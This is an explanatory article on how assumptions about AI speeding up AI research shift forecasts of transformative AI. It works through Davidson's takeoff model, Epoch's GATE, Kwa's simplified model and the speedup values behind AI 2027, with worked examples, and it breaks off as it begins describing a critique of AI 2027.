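# How the assumed speedup of AI research by AI moves forecasts of when transformative AI arrives

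## What is the research speedup, and what exactly does it multiply?

The research speedup is how many times faster research on AI software goes with AI's help than it would without it. At a speedup of 2, a company makes in one year the software progress that would otherwise take two. Software here means the algorithms and data that turn computing power into a capable system, not the chips. The speedup matters to forecasts of transformative AI, which is AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some forecasters estimate when it will arrive by modeling the inputs to AI systems, chiefly computing power and research. Many of them assume that AI will help with AI research well before it can do all of it, and that this help will bring the next systems sooner.

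By the autumn of 2026, AI companies were in what forecasters call partial automation, the period in which AI does some research tasks and people do the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents, working alone, had a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

### A threshold and a rate of growth

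To make a compute-based forecast, a forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a system of the required ability, then projects when developers will have that much. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who based their threshold on the number of operations the human brain performs each second. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report instead estimated the computation needed to train something like a human brain, and its median forecast was 2050.

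Cotra also had to allow for better algorithms, which need less computation for the same result. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training computation by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A laboratory that finds a training method twice as efficient doubles its effective compute, as if it had kept the old method and used twice the computation. The threshold is an amount of effective compute, so developers move towards it as training computation and software efficiency grow.

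Earlier forecasters projected the growth of software efficiency as a trend. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and later GATE, a model from the research group Epoch, made that growth depend on AI. In both models, which use equations from growth economics, AI takes over a rising share of research tasks. This adds to research effort and makes software efficiency grow faster.

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for AI 2027, its April 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, kept the feedback but changed how it sets the threshold. Its December 2025 model extrapolates the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes those measurements. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added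 two more ways to set the threshold, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The threshold is still an amount of effective compute in every version.

The research speedup multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency, one of the two factors in effective compute. It does not change the other factor, the supply of computing power.

### One laboratory, four numbers

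When people talk about AI speeding up AI research, they may mean any of four quantities, and these differ greatly. An imaginary laboratory, with figures invented for easy arithmetic, illustrates the differences.

The laboratory's effective compute doubles four times a year, twice from additional computing power and twice from better software. Its researchers work 40 hours a week, spending 20 hours writing code and 20 on other work, such as choosing experiments and reading results. Then the laboratory gives them AI coding tools.

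The coding uplift is how many times faster they get coding work done with AI help. Suppose it is 4.

The research labour uplift is the increase in the staff's effective work, counting coding and all their other tasks. If the tools don't help with the other 20 hours, the uplift has to be lower than 4, because code and judgement depend on each other and code is worth little without good ideas. A simple model values a week's work at the square root of the product of code produced and other work done. The staff now produce four times the code and the same amount of everything else, so their effective work doubles, which makes the research labour uplift 2. Some writers use "serial labour acceleration" or "researcher uplift" for roughly the same quantity.

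Doubling effective labour does not double the pace of research, because researchers test ideas on chips and the laboratory has no more experiment compute than before. Experiment compute is the computing power used to try things out, as distinct from the final training run. Staff who work faster therefore spend more of the week waiting for results. If software now improves 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI, the research speedup is 1.5.

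Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define the research speedup by comparing two versions of the leading AI company, one with AI and one without any AI system from after 2024, where neither may add much computing power. If the first makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as the second makes in five, the speedup is 5. They called this the "AI R&D progress multiplier", and AI Futures Project later renamed it "AI software R&D uplift". They guessed that AI that sped up coding about a hundredfold would speed up research only about fivefold, since somebody would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to run next.

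The overall progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities improve in total, counting both better software and growth in computing power. In the imaginary laboratory, software used to contribute two doublings a year and now contributes three, while computing power still contributes two. The total has risen from four doublings a year to five, so the overall progress multiplier is 1.25.

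The same tools in the same building therefore yield 4, 2, 1.5 and 1.25, and each figure correctly answers how much faster AI makes the place. Real reports can cause the same confusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while the company's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR treated the staff ratings as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into them and partly because an individual's gain is not an acceleration of the whole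 company. But even accurate ratings could be consistent with a doubling of the pace, because staff were estimating labour uplift, while the doubling refers to how fast capabilities improved.

The confusion can also make a large speedup look small. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's findings that AI had sped up overall progress 1.7-fold, and warned that this is a much larger effect than staff becoming 1.7 times as productive. To speed up that much, the imaginary laboratory would have to go from four doublings a year to 6.8. Computing power would still contribute two, so software would have to contribute 4.8 instead of two. The research speedup would therefore be 2.4, and the labour uplift needed to produce it would be higher still.

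Any such figure also depends on its baseline. METR's doubling is relative to Anthropic's own pace between March 2024 and October 2025, when staff already had some help from AI, and METR attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the company with a hypothetical copy of itself that lacks the newer AI systems. Nobody can observe that copy, which is a good part of why estimates of the research speedup differ so much.

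### Time saved is not output gained

Even the labour uplift can be measured in three ways. METR (2026), in a note on how people switch between tasks, distinguishes the time AI saves on the tasks people used to do, the time it saves on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. In the imaginary laboratory, the old week's 40 hours of work now take 25, with five for the code and 20 for the rest, so the first measure gives an uplift of 1.6. The new week contains as much code as 80 hours once produced, plus the same 20 hours of other work. It would have taken 100 hours without the tools, so the second measure gives an uplift of 2.5. The third measure, the gain in value, is 2, which lies between the other two.

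METR's note shows that this ordering holds generally, provided people divide their time sensibly and know where the tools help them, which they may not. The gap can also become very wide, because when code takes less effort to write, people take on projects that nobody would have bothered with before, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". A programmer who finishes a month-long project in an afternoon has an enormous uplift in speed on that project, but almost none in value if it was hardly worth doing. For this reason, METR asked about value and speed separately in a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026).

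Code output can grow by more than the coding uplift. If the laboratory's staff went from 20 hours of coding a week to 28 and the coding uplift stayed at 4, they would produce 5.6 times as much code as before. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, and that the code may be wordier or less useful than what they once wrote by hand.

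### The speedup now and the speedup at a milestone

A forecast needs a value for the speedup at every point between the present and the threshold. The present value can in principle be measured, but the value at a future milestone has to be assumed because the system does not exist yet. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the scenario had AI speeding up software progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed factors of 5 and then 25 for the later milestones. Even a reliable measurement of 1.5 today would not establish either of those later values or how the speedup moves from one value to the next.

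Three milestones recur in these forecasts:

- Superhuman Coder, from AI 2027, is AI that does any coding task in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked for 30 times the speed, and for 30 times as many copies as the company has human researchers, all on 5% of its computing budget.
- Automated Coder is the somewhat weaker milestone that AI Futures Project has favoured since December 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as the point at which a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
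- Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that can do all of AI research, choosing experiments included, so that human researchers become unnecessary. In AI 2027 this too required 30 times the speed and number; the later definition drops that.

Partial automation continues through both coding milestones and ends only when the Superhuman AI Researcher is reached. The two coding milestones differ in difficulty, so a forecast date for one does not revise a forecast date for the other.

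Forecasters usually publish a median date, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. The median can be later than the year they think most likely, because their distributions have a long tail of late dates. Lifland recalls that the AI 2027 team saw 2027 as close to the most likely year, though some of them had later medians. His own December 2025 distribution for the Automated Coder had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085. His model's median was late 2030, but he added a year and a half to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. A published median may be a model's direct output or a forecaster's adjusted estimate.

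### Why this input can move a date by years

A swing input is one that is uncertain and also strongly affects the result. An input that meets only one of these conditions will not cause much argument about dates.

Suppose the imaginary laboratory is 20 doublings of effective compute from its threshold. Without AI help, it gets there in five years. With a research speedup of 1.5 it takes four years, and with a speedup of 3 it takes two and a half. This calculation leaves out two effects. The speedup should rise as AI improves, which shortens the wait. Research also has diminishing returns, with each further gain in software efficiency taking more effort than the last, which lengthens the wait.

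AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 that it was unclear how much AI was really accelerating researchers' work. Daniel Kokotajlo added that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift than time horizons if good data on it existed. Eleven months later METR, with far better access than outsiders normally get, still thought Anthropic's acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The imaginary laboratory would wait nearly four years at the low end of that range and twenty months at the high end.

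The table lists the main forecasts that depend on this input and the direction each forecast's median date moved. Other inputs changed in the same revisions, so each row shows the combined effect of all the changes.

| Date | Forecast | Direction | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | Earlier | The same method without AI help in research |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and Lifland, for AI 2027 | Earlier | Research by humans alone |
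| December 2025 | AI Futures Project, new model | Later | AI 2027 |
| April 2026 | AI Futures Project, first-quarter update | Earlier | December 2025 |
| August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues, second-quarter update | Slightly earlier | April 2026 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues, after METR's report | Earlier | August 2026 |

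## How does partial automation bring a compute-based forecast forward?

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how a compute-based forecast changes if AI helps with research before it can do all of it. He kept Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors method and added a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research and the research produces better AI. With his preferred settings, help from AI brought the full automation of cognitive work forward by about six years.

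### Cotra's forecast had no loop

Cotra's median estimate was that training transformative AI with 2020 algorithms would take about 10³⁵ computer operations. To project when the largest training run would reach that requirement, she split that run's effective compute into three quantities: spending on computation, operations per dollar, and software efficiency.

Each quantity in Cotra's forecast followed its own schedule, regardless of what AI could do. Operations per dollar doubled every two and a half years, and software efficiency doubled every two to three. Spending grew by only 3% a year once a training run cost about 200 billion dollars. Even if AI had taken over half of all research on algorithms ten years before the threshold, software efficiency in the forecast would still have doubled at the same rate.

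### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

To add the loop, Davidson had to specify how much work AI could do at each level of effective compute. He divided cognitive work into tasks and weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. By his definition, AI can "readily" perform a task if an organisation could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. Automating the task also requires enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace the people.

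Davidson guessed that AI able to do practically all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ operations to train with 2020 algorithms, ten times Cotra's figure for transformative AI. AI able to do 20% of them would take 10³². The largest training run by mid-2022 had used about 3 × 10²⁴. The gap between 20% and 100% is a factor of 10,000 in effective compute, and AI takes over more tasks as developers cross it. In his model, AI can do research tasks somewhat sooner than others, so when it can do 20% of the tasks in the economy, it may already be able to do 40% of those in research.

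The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make the gap a factor of about 100,000. Comparing brain size and IQ among people gave an estimate nearer 100. He settled on 10,000 but thought anything from 10 to 100,000,000 was plausible.

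### What a partly automated staff produces

Suppose AI takes over half of a laboratory's research tasks. The researchers move to the other half and get twice as much of it done. If AI keeps pace on its half, the laboratory's research output doubles. Running many more copies of the AI raises output further, but by less each time, because the researchers' half of the work limits it.

Davidson borrowed a way of calculating this from the economics of automation. It uses a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, which means that the ease of replacing one input with another does not depend on how much of each there is. Write *f* for the share of tasks that AI has taken over, *A* for AI labour and *L* for human labour. In a simple version, effective research labour *E* is:

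$$E=\left[f^{1-\rho}A^{\rho}+(1-f)^{1-\rho}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The substitution parameter ρ determines how well more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. At ρ = 1, one kind can fully replace the other, and *E* is the sum of AI labour and human labour. When ρ is negative, the scarce work limits the total, and the limit tightens as ρ falls. Davidson's best guess for ρ was −0.5.

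In the previous section's imaginary laboratory, where half the work is code and half is everything else, a fourfold increase in code doubled effective labour. That result used the square-root rule, which is the special case ρ = 0. At ρ = −0.5, the same increase raises effective labour only 1.8-fold, and even unlimited code could raise it only fourfold. If AI did all the coding and the staff spent their whole week on the other work, the limit would be eightfold.

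According to the notes Open Philanthropy published with the report, when AI takes over a share *f* of tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *f*). At ρ = −0.5, the factor is at most the cube of that. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by 1.25 to about 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by 4 to 64. Where the result falls in the range depends on how many copies of the AI are running. Davidson expected many copies, with up to a fifth of the world's computing power going to AI that works on software.

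A second CES function can combine this effective labour with experiment compute. If its substitution parameter is negative, extra labour can speed up software progress only up to a limit when compute is fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a parameter of −0.2 as an illustration. With that value and fixed compute, software progress approaches about 32 times its original pace as labour grows without limit.

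Davidson's summary includes experiment compute as a possible bottleneck in software research, but according to a footnote in his full *Takeoff speeds report*, the simulation omits bottlenecks from experiments. If the published results also omit them, they overstate the speed of progress in the last years before full automation. The right value for the bottleneck parameter is also disputed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fitted two models to data from four AI companies and got opposite answers on whether compute can replace research labour.

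### From research to effective compute and back

The next equation turns research into better software. Davidson used a semi-endogenous growth model, a standard tool in economics for describing research in which ideas get harder to find. Let *R* be all the software research anyone has done so far and *I* the research done this year. Each time *R* doubles, software efficiency *S* doubles *r* times, so:

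$$\text{growth rate of } S = r\times\frac{I}{R}$$

Davidson estimated *r* from image recognition. Between 2012 and 2020, the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition system, halved every 16 months, while research input in computer vision grew by about 20% a year. This implies an *r* of about 2.5. Davidson halved that to 1.25, an adjustment similar to one Cotra had made, because researchers get quick feedback on an established benchmark and would get less on a system nobody had built. At 1.25, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 1.7 times as much research as the one before.

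In the equation, if AI doubles the research done this year, *I* doubles while *R* hardly changes, so software improves twice as fast. Davidson also allowed for researchers duplicating each other's work, and his rough best guess was that doubling research effort yields about 1.6 times the progress. The gain fades as *R* grows, so AI has to keep contributing more to sustain the faster pace.

Better software increases effective research labour in two ways. It gives the next training run more effective compute, which produces AI that can do more of the research tasks. It also lets existing chips run more copies of that AI. The extra labour makes software improve faster still.

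Davidson's model has two further feedback loops that are not part of the research speedup as defined here. AI helps design better chips, so a dollar buys more operations, and it enlarges the economy, so there is more money to spend on chips. Epoch AI programmed the model, and its *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives one CES function each for software research, hardware research, and the production of goods and services. Leaving bottlenecks aside, Davidson estimated that AI's help with software and chips becomes significant relative to growing human investment at about 25% automation, and that its effect on spending becomes significant at about 45%.

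A later and much smaller model isolates the software loop. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa reduced it to two equations:

$$\text{growth rate of } S=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}S^{-\beta}$$

$$f=\sigma\big(v\,[\log(CS)-\log H]\big)$$

Here *C* is computing power, *CS* is effective compute, and *H* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and compute contribute, and β determines how quickly research gets harder. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and *v* controls its steepness. When software improves, *CS* rises, so AI takes over more tasks and *f* rises. People then concentrate on the remaining tasks, so *L*/(1 − *f*) grows and software improves faster.

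That term is the same as Davidson's lower bound, 1/(1 − *f*). Kwa derived it by assuming that extra work on automated tasks cannot make up for a shortage of work on the others, which is the limit of the CES function as ρ falls towards minus infinity. He put *f* between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which implies a labour uplift of between 1.33 and 2. Computing power follows a fixed schedule in his model, as it did in Cotra's, so AI can speed up its own development only through software.

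### A fixed distance at a rising speed

Take the imaginary laboratory again, which without AI help needs five years to cover the 20 doublings to its threshold. Now let the research speedup rise steadily from 1 at the start to 5 at the threshold, in proportion to the distance covered. After *x* doublings the speedup is 1 + *x*/5. Computing power still adds two doublings a year and software now adds 2 + 0.4*x*, so the total speed is 4 + 0.4*x*. The time needed is:

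$$\int_0^{20}\frac{dx}{4+0.4x}=2.5\ln 3\approx 2.75\text{ years}$$

The table divides the journey into four equal distances.

| Doublings covered | Research speedup | Time without AI help | Time with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1 to 2 | 15 months | 12 months |
| 5 to 10 | 2 to 3 | 15 months | 9 months |
| 10 to 15 | 3 to 4 | 15 months | 7 months |
| 15 to 20 | 4 to 5 | 15 months | 5 months |
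| Whole distance | 1 to 5 | 60 months | 33 months |

A fivefold speedup at the threshold therefore cuts the wait by a little less than half. The laboratory progresses quickly near the threshold, but it spends most of the wait at earlier stages, where the speedup is still small. Computing power also keeps growing at the same rate, so even at the threshold effective compute grows only three times as fast as it would without AI.

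The forecast depends heavily on when AI starts to help. Suppose AI gives no help for the first ten doublings and the speedup then rises from 1 to 5 over the last ten. The first half takes two and a half years and the second about 1.4, for a total of nearly four years instead of 2.75, even though the final speedup and the threshold are the same in both cases.

If the effective compute required for full automation stays fixed, full automation arrives sooner when there is a wider gap between the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate 100%. AI can then do a useful share of research while effective compute is still far below the full requirement, so developers have its help for more of the remaining increase. If the gap is narrow, that help starts only shortly before full automation and can save little time.

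Davidson gives a toy example in which speed is inversely proportional to the distance remaining. At constant speed, the last 80% of the distance takes 0.8 units of time. At the rising speed it takes 0.32, which is 2.5 times faster and close to the full simulation's result. The speed becomes infinite at the very end, but the whole journey still takes half as long as it would at constant speed.

The simulated acceleration also comes late. Davidson reported that the median doubling time for software was 2.9 years a decade before full automation, 2.4 years with five years left, 1.2 years with two years left, and about ten weeks in the final year. Rising human investment accounts for part of this acceleration. The steepest acceleration comes when full automation is already close, so it can't bring the date forward by much.

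### How many years the loop saves

Under Davidson's best guesses, it would take about 12 years without help from AI to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Help from AI in software, hardware and the wider economy shortens this to about five years.

That is the length of the final stretch, and the effect on the arrival date is similar but a little smaller. Davidson compared his dates with those from Cotra's method for three training requirements. The gap between 20% and 100% of tasks widens as the training requirement rises.

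| Operations needed with 2020 algorithms | Gap in effective compute | Cotra's method | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10³³ | 1,000-fold | 2043 | 2038 |
| About 10³⁶ | 10,000-fold | 2050 | 2044 |
| About 10³⁹ | 1,000,000-fold | 2062 | 2050 |

The table understates the shift because its two date columns describe slightly different events. Cotra's date is for transformative AI, while Davidson's is for AI that could automate practically all cognitive work, which is harder to achieve.

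In the middle row, Davidson attributed about six years of the shift to help from AI before full automation. Faster growth in spending on training runs accounted for another two years, and other changes pushed the date back somewhat. Without the six years from AI's help, his 2044 forecast would be about 2050. That is the nearest thing to a forecast from his model without the loop, but it comes from adding up approximate effects, not from a separate simulation. The six years also include AI's contribution to chip design and economic growth, so the research speedup alone would have brought the date forward by less.

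Davidson then varied the inputs together in 10,000 simulations. The median date for full automation was 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's method with the same distribution of training requirements. A tenth of the simulations reached full automation before 2030, and at least a tenth had not reached it by 2100.

Some of the other inputs mattered as much as the loop or more.

| Change in assumptions | Effect on the date of full automation |
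|---|---|
| Median training requirement of about 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶ | About 10 years earlier |
| Help from AI before full automation | About 6 years earlier |
| Longer thinking time for a trained model can replace part of its training | About 5 years earlier |
| *r* of 2.5 for software instead of 1.25 | About 3 years earlier |
| Faster growth in the share of world output spent on a training run | About 2 years earlier |

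Davidson also varied each input alone and ranked the inputs by how strongly they affected the time between 20% and 100% automation. The training requirement ranked first and the size of the gap second, ahead of the penalty for duplicated research and the value of *r*. The parameter for how far unautomated tasks hold research back ranked sixth, although it most directly determines how much AI speeds up research during partial automation. The ranking doesn't apply to the arrival date, which an input can affect differently, as the size of the gap does.

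In Kwa's much simpler model, a higher β (the rate at which research gets harder) and a slower conversion of better AI into automated tasks delayed the date for 99% automation the most. The relative weights of labour and compute made little difference because both were growing fast.

Six years may be too many. Davidson's model assumes that laboratories use a new AI system as soon as they have it, and that researchers whose tasks it takes over move to other work at once. Delays in either step would push the date back, though he expected them to be short in AI research, which has fewer regulations to satisfy and no wary customers to persuade. The model also leaves out training data, which may be slow to improve even when code and ideas are plentiful. For reasons like these, Davidson's own estimate of the time from 20% to 100% was generally about 30% longer than his simulations gave.

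### Epoch's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds the same loop into an integrated assessment model, a type familiar from climate economics that connects a technical process to the whole economy. As in Davidson's model, the loop includes hardware as well as software. AI Futures Project notes that the training requirement in both models comes from biological anchors.

The two models differ most clearly in how they treat investment. Davidson set the growth rates of spending by hand. In his model, investment accelerates when the world "wakes up" to AI's potential, which he assumed would happen once AI could automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. He called these assumptions "hacky" and acknowledged that they left out investors' incentives. GATE includes adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to expand computing equipment and other capital quickly. These costs slow the feedback through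 chips and factories, but better algorithms can still spread to existing chips.

Users of GATE can change how well AI and human work substitute for each other, how much research yields and how much effective compute full automation requires. According to AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034, while Davidson's model originally gave 2040. The training requirement, the growth of computing power and the returns to research could each account for a six-year difference, so the gap doesn't measure how much more GATE speeds up research.

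### Faster trends are not a larger speedup

AI Futures Project reports that, with newer data, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had expected. The model's 2023 date was 2040 according to AI Futures Project, 2043 or 2044 according to Davidson, and 2045 according to Epoch. The newer data brought the forecast forward by roughly a decade, more than the loop did in 2023.

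The cause was a change in the underlying trends. The imaginary laboratory's forecast can move in the same way without any change in how much AI helps. Suppose computing power and software without AI each turn out to contribute three doublings a year instead of two. The distance is still 20 doublings and the speedup still rises from 1 to 5, but the laboratory now arrives after 22 months instead of 33. Someone who saw only the two dates might conclude that AI had become a better researcher, although the forecaster had only corrected two growth rates.

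Faster trends also reduce the time that the speedup can save. At the old growth rates, AI's help cut the laboratory's wait from 60 months to 33, saving 27. At the new rates, it cuts the wait from 40 months to 22, saving 18, which is the same proportion of a shorter wait. The six years that Davidson attributed to AI's help in 2023 would therefore shrink in a version of his model with an earlier arrival date, even if all the assumptions about automation stayed the same.

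In real data, it is hard to separate AI's contribution to software progress from the progress researchers would have made without it. A measured trend in software efficiency reflects whatever help researchers had at the time, so once they use AI every day, the trend already includes some of its contribution. A forecaster who treats this trend as the pace without AI, and then multiplies it by the full research speedup, counts that contribution twice.

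## What speedup did AI 2027 assume, and how much did it matter?

Two of the forecasts behind AI 2027 used the research speedup. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a company would build a Superhuman Coder, and Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how quickly much stronger systems would follow. Together, they put the speedup at about 1.1 in early 2025, 5 at the Superhuman Coder, and 2,000 at superintelligence. Only the speedup up to the Superhuman Coder could affect its date, and in Lifland's preferred model it made that date a little over two years earlier.

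### From time horizons to a Superhuman Coder

The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two models extends METR's time-horizon trend. It starts from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes, and doubles that horizon every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a Superhuman Coder would need a horizon of about ten working years on METR's tasks, partly because real projects give much poorer feedback than those tasks. Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough.

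Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings, or 73 months at a constant rate. The forecasters added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, for a total of 77 months. They then shortened this to allow for AI's help with research along the way, which they called "intermediate speedups". They also subtracted about a month because companies have better models in-house than they have released.

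AI 2027 gave a probability of 40% to 45% to a steeper curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. On that curve, all future doublings together take at most 45 months, so AI reaches even an enormous time horizon by about the end of 2028. This acceleration is separate from the research speedup and is based on a guess that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks.

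Lifland gave more weight to the other model, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, then listed the abilities it would still lack, such as handling large codebases or working from vague instructions. They expressed each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland's median gaps add up to about three and a half years, and Jurkovic's to about two and three quarters. Here too, intermediate speedups shorten the total.

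### Where the values came from

Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster, a speedup of 1.03 to 1.3. He guessed 1.05 to 1.6 for AI that had matched the best people on RE-Bench. Neither range came from a measurement. He and Lifland thought AI that good at RE-Bench might make many researchers 50% more productive, and that limits on computing power might reduce this to a 15% gain in algorithmic progress.

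To estimate how much the Superhuman Coder would speed up AI research, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked what a research team could do if code took almost no time to write. The team could temporarily give all its chips to the most important project without leaving them idle while someone programmed, which the two thought would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. It could also run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste fewer runs on bugs (1.2 to 2) and test more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). They took off up to 20% because copies of one AI share its blind spots. Multiplying these factors gave 5.8, and they settled on 5, which they called "just a guess".

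The simulations that forecast when the Superhuman Coder would arrive used different values. Jurkovic's median was 5.5, with an 80% range of 2 to 20, and Lifland's was 8.5, with a range of 2.5 to 40.

When Kokotajlo and Lifland applied the same kind of breakdown to the Superhuman AI Researcher, they got a speedup of 417 times. They thought this was too high and used surveys instead. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that their work would go 60% as fast with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for AI companies, whose research needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Researchers who think 30 times as fast have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought, so their research would go about seven times as fast (22% of 30). Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times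 as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, then reduced the result for lack of diversity, which gave a speedup of 26 times.

A separate survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies gave 24 after two adjustments, and Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland had derived that factor from the answers of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

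The next value is also based on those friends' answers. Their median estimate was that a company made up of its best researchers would be 3.25 times as fast as one made up of its median researchers, just from choosing better experiments. The next milestone, a "superintelligent AI researcher", is two such steps beyond the best human, which multiplies the speedup by about 10, from 25 to 250. For artificial superintelligence, which is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task, the forecasters extended the same reasoning and reduced the answer to a further factor of 8, giving 2,000.

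The table gives their median estimates, which assume that training runs use no more computing power than before. The four years in the first row exclude a 15% chance that the first Superhuman Coder can already do all of AI research.

| Milestone reached | Research speedup | Time to the next milestone, people only | With AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder | 5 | 4 years | About 4 months |
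| Superhuman AI Researcher | 25 | 19 years | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | About 2 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

The later values squeeze more than a century of human research into about a year.

### How the speedup rises along the way

The published code needs a speedup for every point between the start and the Superhuman Coder. Let *p* be the fraction of the distance covered, *m*₀ the speedup at the start and *m*₁ the speedup at the end. The speedup at *p* is:

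$$m(p)=m_0\left(\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)^{p}$$

The speedup grows by the same percentage over each equal part of the distance. If it rises from 1.1 to 5, the value halfway is 1.1 × √(5/1.1), or about 2.3. A straight line between the same endpoints would give about 3.

Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that software and computing power had contributed equally to AI progress in 2024. The code averages the speedup with the growth rate of computing power, which it sets to 1 at first:

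$$\text{overall speed}=\frac{m(p)+1}{2}$$

| Distance covered | Research speedup | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| A quarter | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Half | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Three quarters | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| All | 5 | 3 |

Adding up the time spent at each speed gives 61% of the original wait, so five years becomes a little over three. If the final speedup is Lifland's 8.5 instead of 5, the wait falls to 52% of the original. That would shorten his 77-month estimate from the simple model, before the adjustment for in-house models, to about 40 months.

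### What happens without the speedups

Lifland called the speedup important in both models. In an online discussion of the forecast, one participant guessed that the wait for the Superhuman Coder would be about 1.5 times as long without the speedup, then ran the code with the speedup removed. Lifland's median moved from around the start of 2029 to March 2031, which lengthened the wait, counted from April 2025, from about 45 months to 71.

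Some of those 26 months come from a separate assumption that other sources of progress will slow. In the RE-Bench model, growth in computing power halves from 2029 because companies can't keep raising their spending so quickly, and progress due to human researchers slows from about 2028. Without AI's help, more of the progress has to happen in these slower years, so it takes longer.

The run without speedups still allowed for a steeper time-horizon curve, so it doesn't show what a plain extrapolation would give. That curve matters most in the simpler model, where even Lifland's ten-year requirement can be met within four years without AI speeding up research.

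In May 2025 Lifland revised both models. The simpler model's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the RE-Bench model's from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest cause was a better treatment of diminishing returns, which added 13 months to the simpler model's median and eight to the RE-Bench model's.

In the April version, a speedup of 2 doubled the pace of software progress regardless of how much research had already been done. The revised version combines labour and computing power into research effort and applies AI's multiplier to that effort. It treats diminishing returns as Davidson's model does. Extra effort from AI uses up the easier improvements sooner, so the same multiplier saves less time. Diminishing returns also slow human research, so only part of the 13 or eight months is due to AI having a weaker effect.

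The other changes mattered less. Lifland made the steeper curve less likely at short time horizons and more likely at long ones, which moved the simpler model's forecast five months later and the other model's one month earlier. A new schedule for the growth of research staff moved the RE-Bench model's forecast four months later. Lifland said the revised models still gave a roughly 25% to 40% probability of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027.

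### Running the formula backwards

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* in June. Most of it concerns the April version. In one test, titotal ran the speedup formula backwards from 2025, using negative values of *p*, to see what it implied about the past.

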